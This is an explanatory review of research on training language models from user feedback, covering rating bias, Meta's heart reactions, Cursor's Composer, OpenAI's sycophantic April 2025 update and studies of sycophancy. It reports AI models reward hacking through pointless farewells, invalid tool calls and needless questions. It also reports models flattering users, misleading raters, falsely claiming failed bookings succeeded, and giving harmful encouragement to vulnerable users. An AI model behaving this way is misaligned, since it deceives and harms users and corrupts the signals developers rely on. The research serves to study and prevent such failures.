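Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, compared corrections in a simulation where they knew the true share of good answers. They took about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of which counted as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one. The plain average of the ratings was 26.2%, 36 points too low. Inverse-probability weighting, a standard correction that gives more weight to topics where few people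 respond, raised the estimate to 37.9%. That was still 25 points too low because the method corrects for differences between topics, and most of the bias came from unhappy people responding more often than happy people within each topic.

Their best method added the outside assumptions that about 7% of satisfied people respond and that dissatisfied people are typically 2.5 times as likely to. Its estimate was 54.8%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan seem too optimistic when they say an operator can read such figures off any feedback dashboard. A dashboard shows 10 thumbs down and 8 thumbs up, but turning those counts into response rates requires knowing how many people were satisfied, which is what the method is trying to estimate. The simulation also favored the method, since the assumed 7% matched the average response rate of its satisfied users. When the researchers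 made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the method was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by only 2.5. A developer would do better to ask a random sample of users for a rating and use their answers to estimate k, though some of them will decline as well.

Comparing two versions of a model is easier than measuring either one, because if k is the same for both, the version with the higher observed approval also satisfies more people. The comparison can mislead when a new version changes who responds. In the example, if 2% of the 800 satisfied people leave a thumbs up instead of 1%, approval rises from 44% to 62% even though the new version satisfies no more people than the old one.

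### What silence means

Many products rely on behaviour, such as whether someone copied a response, instead of ratings. These signals are more plentiful than ratings, but they usually record only approval. If someone didn't copy a response, it could have been bad, or they could have learned what they needed just by reading it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this as a product:

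copy = satisfied × inclined to act

Both terms on the right are 1 or 0, so a copy appears only when someone is satisfied and inclined to copy. That inclination varies a lot by situation. People copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model trained to score every uncopied response as bad will therefore learn to give friendly chats low scores.

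Their method trains one model to estimate satisfaction and another to estimate the inclination to act, and uses both to interpret cases where the user takes no action. For example, the models might estimate a 60% chance that the user was satisfied with a response and a 30% chance that they were inclined to copy it. A copy requires both, so the chance of no copy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 82%. The chance that the user was satisfied but didn't copy is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. An uncopied response therefore still has a 51% chance (0.42 / 0.82) of having satisfied the user, and training counts it as about half good instead of wholly bad.

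In tests on three public datasets with simulated copying, this improved the reward models considerably. On one dataset, the predictions explained 79% of the variation in true preferences, up from 55%, and on another 31%, up from 12%. The method is provably unbiased, but only if the estimated chances are right, which can't be checked from copying data. A copying rate of 8% could come from 80% satisfaction and a 10% inclination to copy, or from 40% satisfaction and a 20% inclination.

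Richer logs may help separate the two. Chang and colleagues recorded paid volunteers' mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze as they read answers from language models. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two answers a person preferred about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse data was more informative for long answers, where people have to scroll. The signal is still weak, and nine percentage points is a small gain for asking people to have their eyes tracked.

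### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough at Meta's scale, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They tested how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down each predicted whether new users were still active in their second week, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on their first day. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation, but this may be because people who already like the chatbot leave more hearts and also come back more often.

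The team then trained a reward model to predict hearts from the response and up to ten turns of the conversation. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, or 100,000 out of a million examples. This makes the predicted probabilities far too high, but training needs only the ranking of responses. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages, which few products have.

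Hearts also differ from annotators' judgements because users don't compare two responses to the same prompt. Each example has one response and one label, so the reward model learns to predict the label instead of the winner of a pair. To check that such a model could still rank responses, the team split the pairs in a public comparison dataset and trained a model on the individual responses. Accuracy at picking the better response of a pair fell by only 3%.

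The finished reward model scored a message with a heart above a message without one 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score to block releases that users would like less. However, nobody had trained those versions to raise the score, so the correlation is weak evidence about a version trained that way. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave proper refusals of harmful requests lower scores because people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

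Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward, which came from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety reward. They differed only in the weight given to hearts. During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. After training, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions.

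| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed.

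Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Only the gaps between such scores are meaningful, so the Bradley-Terry formula shows the size of the loss better than percentages do. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, the loss is real but modest, because annotators would prefer the response from the version without hearts about 52% of the time with the lower weight (a gap of 0.07) and 56% with the higher one (a gap of 0.25).

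The goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight began saying goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In another case, a user said hello, and a reply saying it had been nice chatting scored well with the reward model. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

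In Wang and colleagues' terms, a goodbye raises the inclination to act without raising satisfaction. The rate of hearts doesn't distinguish between the two, and the A/B test also counted hearts. Still, goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. If messages containing "bye" attract twice the usual hearts, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, and hearts don't measure whether that did people any good. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should remove the incentive for pointless farewells.

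### How certain the gains were

The significance test for these results is simple enough to redo. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and the calculation uses exactly a million. At a rate of 0.1%, that gives about 1,000 hearts for the version without the heart reward, 1,097 for the weight of 0.1 and 1,280 for the weight of 0.3. For events this rare, the standard error of the difference between two counts is close to the square root of their sum:

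√(1,000 + 1,097) ≈ 46

The first gain is 97 hearts, or 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3.4% of the time, just under the conventional 5% limit. The 95% range runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts, so the true gain could be from under 1% to almost 19%. The second gain is 280 hearts, or 5.9 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

But this treats a million prompts as a million independent trials, and Meta randomised users, not prompts. Someone who likes sending hearts may send twenty in an afternoon, and all twenty land in the same group. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by

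1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ measures how alike one user's prompts are in whether they receive a heart. A multiplier of 1.17 is enough to push the smaller gain past the 5% limit. With ten prompts per user, that takes a ρ of only 0.02, and habits of sending hearts could easily differ between people by more than that. The larger gain would survive until the multiplier reached about nine, which would take a ρ of almost 0.9 with ten prompts per user, or 0.16 with fifty.

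The 28% result is probably real, but the 9.7% result remains unproven, and it is the one for the lower weight, which the researchers recommend as the healthier balance. Meta could settle the question without another experiment by calculating a rate for each user and comparing the averages.

### CharacterFlywheel and version 12

A second team at Meta came to a more sceptical view of the same kind of signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user was active at all, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at least once. Both start from a total for each user, which avoids the problem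 with counting prompts.

The main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses for how engaging they were. The team also trained reward models on user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the person sent another message within ten minutes. It decided that these were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delay.** People tend to ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the concrete answer that follows it. A reward model trained on this data prefers a long answer to a useful question.
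- **Endings.** Thumbs up cluster at the end of conversations, among the thank-yous and good-nights, so the reward model learns to favor flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- **Uneven ratios.** The proportion of positive reactions differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning anything about the quality of a response.
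- **Context.** A user who was already happy three messages ago will probably react well to the next message too. The reward model picks up on the earlier mood and gives the credit to the latest response.

In all these cases, a reaction isn't matched to the response that prompted it. Meta's goodbyes fit the description of endings exactly. Choosing a different signal may only replace one bias with another. Rewarding a model when people send another message should discourage farewells, but it could also encourage answers that leave people needing to ask again, as happened with search queries at Bing.

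The team kept two of the signals, thumbs up and continued conversation, for a milder form of training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward models rank them, and the next version learns to imitate the best one.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch improved on their predecessors in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9% among real users. A reward model based on user traffic rated its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the reward model rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, a warning sign that was available before version 12 launched. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions.

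Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of response that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat any win rate above 65% as a danger sign, aim for 60%, and watch for disagreement between the two sets of prompts. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the 65% limit is based on one failure, and the team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to curb the emojis, so the limit may not fully explain the improvement. Another product with a different reward model would need its own limit. Checking whether two reward signals agree seems easier to apply elsewhere.

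Two smaller experiments show how quickly such a system goes out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' choice 72.5% of the time on the latest batch in its training period, but only 57.2% of the time on October's batch. Adding October's data raised the figure back to 72.1%. The team also trained two models that differed only in whether their prompts came from recent conversations or from conversations with older versions, and the model trained on recent prompts achieved 10.6% more depth.

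Biases can also come from sources other than the reward. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Users can more easily see whether an answer worked when the task is programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the coding model in its editor, on its users' reactions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions.

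In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns people's reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests for regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, which helps because the feedback then concerns the current model or one very close to it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no margins of error for either figure.

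An edit that the user keeps is a better signal than a heart because it doesn't depend on the user deciding to give feedback, it concerns a specific piece of work, and a programmer who keeps a broken edit will often soon discover the problem. Even so, Composer learned to exploit the rewards in at least two ways.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. On tasks Composer would probably have failed, training made ordinary failed attempts less likely and other outputs more likely, and Composer began to produce invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

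In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so a response with no edit carried no risk. Suppose an edit that the user keeps scores 1, an edit that they reject scores −1, and a clarifying question scores 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50%, however many questions Composer has already asked. Cursor's staff noticed the fall in editing while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

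The opposite happened with the answer checker, which rewarded guessing because "I don't know" scored no higher than a wrong answer, and with Meta's thumbs up, which discouraged clarifying questions. In all three cases, the outcome depended on how the developer scored responses that didn't attempt the task.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, since every step from logging to reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than on a benchmark, where it simply raises the score. Real users with work to do are less forgiving, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report.

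Their examples support only part of this. Neither exploit involved fooling a user. The model benefited from broken calls because Cursor had deleted the evidence before calculating the reward, and from asking questions because the reward didn't penalise doing nothing. If the questions annoyed users, their annoyance didn't lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour. Staff could have caught it just as well by tracking how often the model made edits on a benchmark. Jackson and colleagues also write that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but the difficulty is making sure that it does.

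A fairer claim is that users are hard to fool about things they can check. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a similar claim with small language models and simulated users. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge accepted as successes. The experiments varied the judge.

In a simulated online shop, models that learned from the true outcome rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that learned from their own ratings of their work reached 55 by day 7 but fell back to 27 by day 14. Kongsilp then used a separate model, left unchanged by training, to judge the user's reaction. This worked reasonably well when the simulated users were blunt. With more realistic users, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. The separate model had classified messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as praise,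 so the models being trained had learned from attempts in which they had bought nothing.

An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached by learning from the true outcome. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had been real successes. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the models that used the true outcome. Kongsilp suspects that having so few attempts to learn from contributed to the decline but doesn't know what caused it.

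The experiment most relevant to Cursor's claim used a customer-service benchmark. The simulated customers could read the conversation but couldn't see the company's database, where the result was recorded. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, even though it had failed to do so. The reader understood such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger of the two models dropped from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its overall score, to 13%, so misleading feedback can't explain the whole decline. On airline tasks, which the models had practised, the gap was much wider, at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions.

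These were very small models that learned by imitating accepted attempts, and the people were simulated. The rates of decay therefore won't carry over to a product like Composer, but the difference between the shop and the airline probably will. A programmer can see at once that a button doesn't work and will undo the edit, but may keep an edit with a security hole for months. Until someone finds the hole, Cursor's reward counts that edit as a success.

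## When users approve of answers that do not help them

A programmer who keeps an edit with a security hole approves of it because the flaw isn't visible. Users also approve of unhelpful answers because they enjoy being agreed with, and because they usually rate an answer before they see its consequences. For example, someone can give a thumbs up to an angry resignation letter at night and regret the letter the next day.

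These causes need different remedies. If users can't judge an answer, an expert or a better tool may be able to. If the consequences are slow, the developer can ask users again later. Neither remedy helps much with people who like agreement and never find out that it was undeserved. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the same three reasons why feedback goes wrong, and adds that some users may reward harmful answers on purpose.

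### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger.

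Adding a new reward can make training favor flattery even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.3 lower on users' thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer still leads by 0.05, but if they make up 50%, it trails by 0.05. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings.

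The warning signs before release were weak. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong decision.

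The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then announced changes to its release rules.

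### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details that the company's account leaves out. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred the responses of the released version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. The reporters describe it as too eager to keep conversations going and to praise people extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

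OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but the employees describe a channel devoted to it. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

The return rates are the most important detail for anyone choosing a measure, but OpenAI's account doesn't report them. If the employees are right, users' stated preferences and their behavior both wrongly favored HH. Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they are likely to fail for different reasons, and flattery can raise both stated preferences and return rates.

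Testers liked a model that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated within a weekend, possibly because people notice flattery more easily when someone else receives it. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Anyone reading that exchange can see the problem, but a person with a real business plan may feel encouraged by a similar reply. The complaints may also have come from a minority too small to affect the averages in an A/B test.

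The rollback didn't restore a neutral model. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and we can't tell from case reports how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But the cases are examples of the kind of harm that an average approval rate can miss.

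### Raters who couldn't check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to reject bad answers.

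One version of the story model learned from a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks people tend to make.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
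| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The trained story models gave more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

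In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the study's code. It cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the story. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

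When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned to do little better than guess, so the missing text seems to have been the main obstacle. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that cut-off text was a less severe problem in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the problems.

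The experiment is therefore evidence about a narrower situation than the paper's title suggests. Training on approval produces better arguments for the same wrong answers when neither the model nor the reward can draw on the facts, but it may improve accuracy considerably when both can. Before training on people's ratings, a developer should check that the raters had what they needed to judge, such as the source document, a working copy of the program and enough time.

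### Advice that takes the user's side

More information can't settle some questions, such as whether someone should apologise to their sister. People who ask for this kind of advice usually have a preferred answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often models take the user's side. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had answered yes to all of them, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

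Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people talked with a model for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

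| Effect of sycophancy, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

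Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Many participants described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest, so asking users whether a model is biased towards them wouldn't reliably reveal sycophancy.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so the differences may be larger than they would be in a comparison with neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right to. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem if one accepts a Reddit forum's verdict on who was in the wrong.

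People also choose sycophantic models when they can compare them with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some people evidently wanted something other than useful advice, and a single approval score would hide that difference. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a similar preference in politics, where 3,285 people preferred chatbots that shared their views and held more extreme views after short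 conversations.

Hall and Hart (2026) compared how much people liked a chatbot with signs that they had learned from it. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. People liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to a challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

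People can feel that they have learned when they haven't, just as METR's programmers felt faster while working more slowly, so the feeling is weak evidence of learning. Longer messages are better evidence of effort than of understanding. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* had a firmer test because its 807 participants made predictions that the researchers could score. People whose first predictions were wrong made more accurate final predictions after talking to a model that disagreed than after talking to a supportive one. This doesn't mean that models should disagree by default, which would be no more honest than praising by default. Someone whose first prediction is right needs a model that can recognise it.

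The third chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment was a popular model with no special instructions, and it affected people much as the agreeing one did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users similarly gave an ordinary model about the same ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust as two deliberately sycophantic versions, while an objective version scored lower on respect. A developer who uses the current model as a neutral baseline may therefore be comparing one sycophantic model with another.

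### Ratings before and after people act

These experiments lasted minutes, so they couldn't show whether people changed their minds later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs or with value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their own values.

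A transcript seldom shows whether a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions were actually distorted, so the researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation for its potential to distort them. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Examples included Claude agreeing with a user that they were the target of a conspiracy, calling a partner "toxic" and writing complete messages for someone to send to a love interest.

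To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Approval instead fell below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave more thumbs up than average.

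The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret will give worse ratings. The exception may be more informative. Delaying a rating improves it only if people come to see what went wrong, and someone who has cut off their family because of an imaginary conspiracy has felt the consequences but doesn't blame them on a mistake.

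The ratings have other limits. The people who leave them aren't typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Some people may also simply want to defer to an AI, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering responses, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This result is better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a developer who wants fewer disempowering answers would need to directly reward answers that are not disempowering.

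### A model that singled out vulnerable users

A fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand hardly affects an average. Williams and colleagues showed how training on feedback can by itself produce such a fault.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. The model then trained on the ratings, talked to more simulated users and trained again. The researchers tried four situations:

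- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Therapy.** Users wanted encouragement for things such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
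- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to use clues in what users said about themselves to give the 2% harmful encouragement and treat everyone else properly.

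The rule for the best trade between reward and drift helps explain this, because it applies to each prompt separately, regardless of how many people send that kind of prompt. Suppose that 90% of vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement, 40% approve of good advice, and b is 0.1. The gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of encouragement by exp(5), or about 148, so a model that encouraged these users 1% of the time would come to do so 60% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the rest prefer good advice so strongly that they almost never get harmful encouragement, the overall rate would rise from 1% to only 1.2%. As long as the model can tell vulnerable users from others, having few of them slows the learning but doesn't change how the model eventually treats them.

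Ordinary checks would probably miss this. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Reading transcripts at random isn't much better, because someone who reads 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. A more effective check would be to write test conversations for people in difficult situations and look at the results for each group.

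Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to 75% of the training examples, though it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the resulting model discouraged people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

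The researchers told the simulated users what ratings to give, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that the problem can arise even if few do. Paid annotators are somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

### What people do and what they say they want

A common suggestion is to pay less attention to what people do (their revealed preferences) and more to what they say they want (their stated preferences). The best-known comparison of the two on a large platform is an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked users about the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm,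 which ranked posts by predicted engagement, showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose.

Ranking by stated preferences instead would have reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people more posts from their own political side, since they said they liked those.

For chatbots, that side effect is the main problem. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy raised both ratings and willingness to return, and OpenAI's employees described a similar pattern with HH. Someone who scrolls past an infuriating post may wish they hadn't seen it, but people enjoy flattery and rate it well. Replacing return visits with a satisfaction survey as the measure of success would therefore help less for a chatbot than for a social network.

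More specific questions may help developers tell whether users approve of an answer because it helped them. The people who chose the sycophantic AI because it understood them didn't claim that its advice was more useful, so a survey can ask about understanding and usefulness separately. Developers can also make users' answers affect what they get. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and told them that the choice would take effect for 1% of participants. This gives people more reason to answer seriously, but some may still prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

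### Warmth and paternalism

Some people value validation for good reasons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied what people wrote online about ChatGPT's sycophancy. In about 9% of the discussions, users raised serious concerns, such as the model supporting poor decisions. But others found its support therapeutic, and some pointed out that psychotherapists also use validation. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users told the company it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let people choose a friendlier personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

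These users have a point, but a model can be kind to someone who has behaved badly while disagreeing with what they did. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply, warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsement did. The objective version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* received low marks for respect, which suggests that developers should work on making models disagree kindly before concluding that people can't bear disagreement.

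The paternalism objection is harder to answer. Researchers who say that an answer didn't help have usually decided for themselves what counts as help. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as good, but a person leaving an abusive partner may be right not to try. When OpenAI's staff debated AI companions in 2020, some argued that adults should be allowed to do what they want. Sharma and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower that person, even with good intentions, and that choosing to defer to someone isn't necessarily harmful.

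The case against relying on user approval is stronger when an answer fails by the user's own standard than when it fails only by the researchers'. A traveller whose flight was never booked is worse off by their own standard, and so is someone who wanted an accurate prediction and got a wrong one. But users may reasonably disagree with researchers about whether a person should apologise. For such questions, a developer could measure whether the user understood the other person's side and reached their own decision, without scoring what they decided. Relying only on approval isn't neutral either, because it favours what a person wants when rating over what they may want next week.

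### Asking again later

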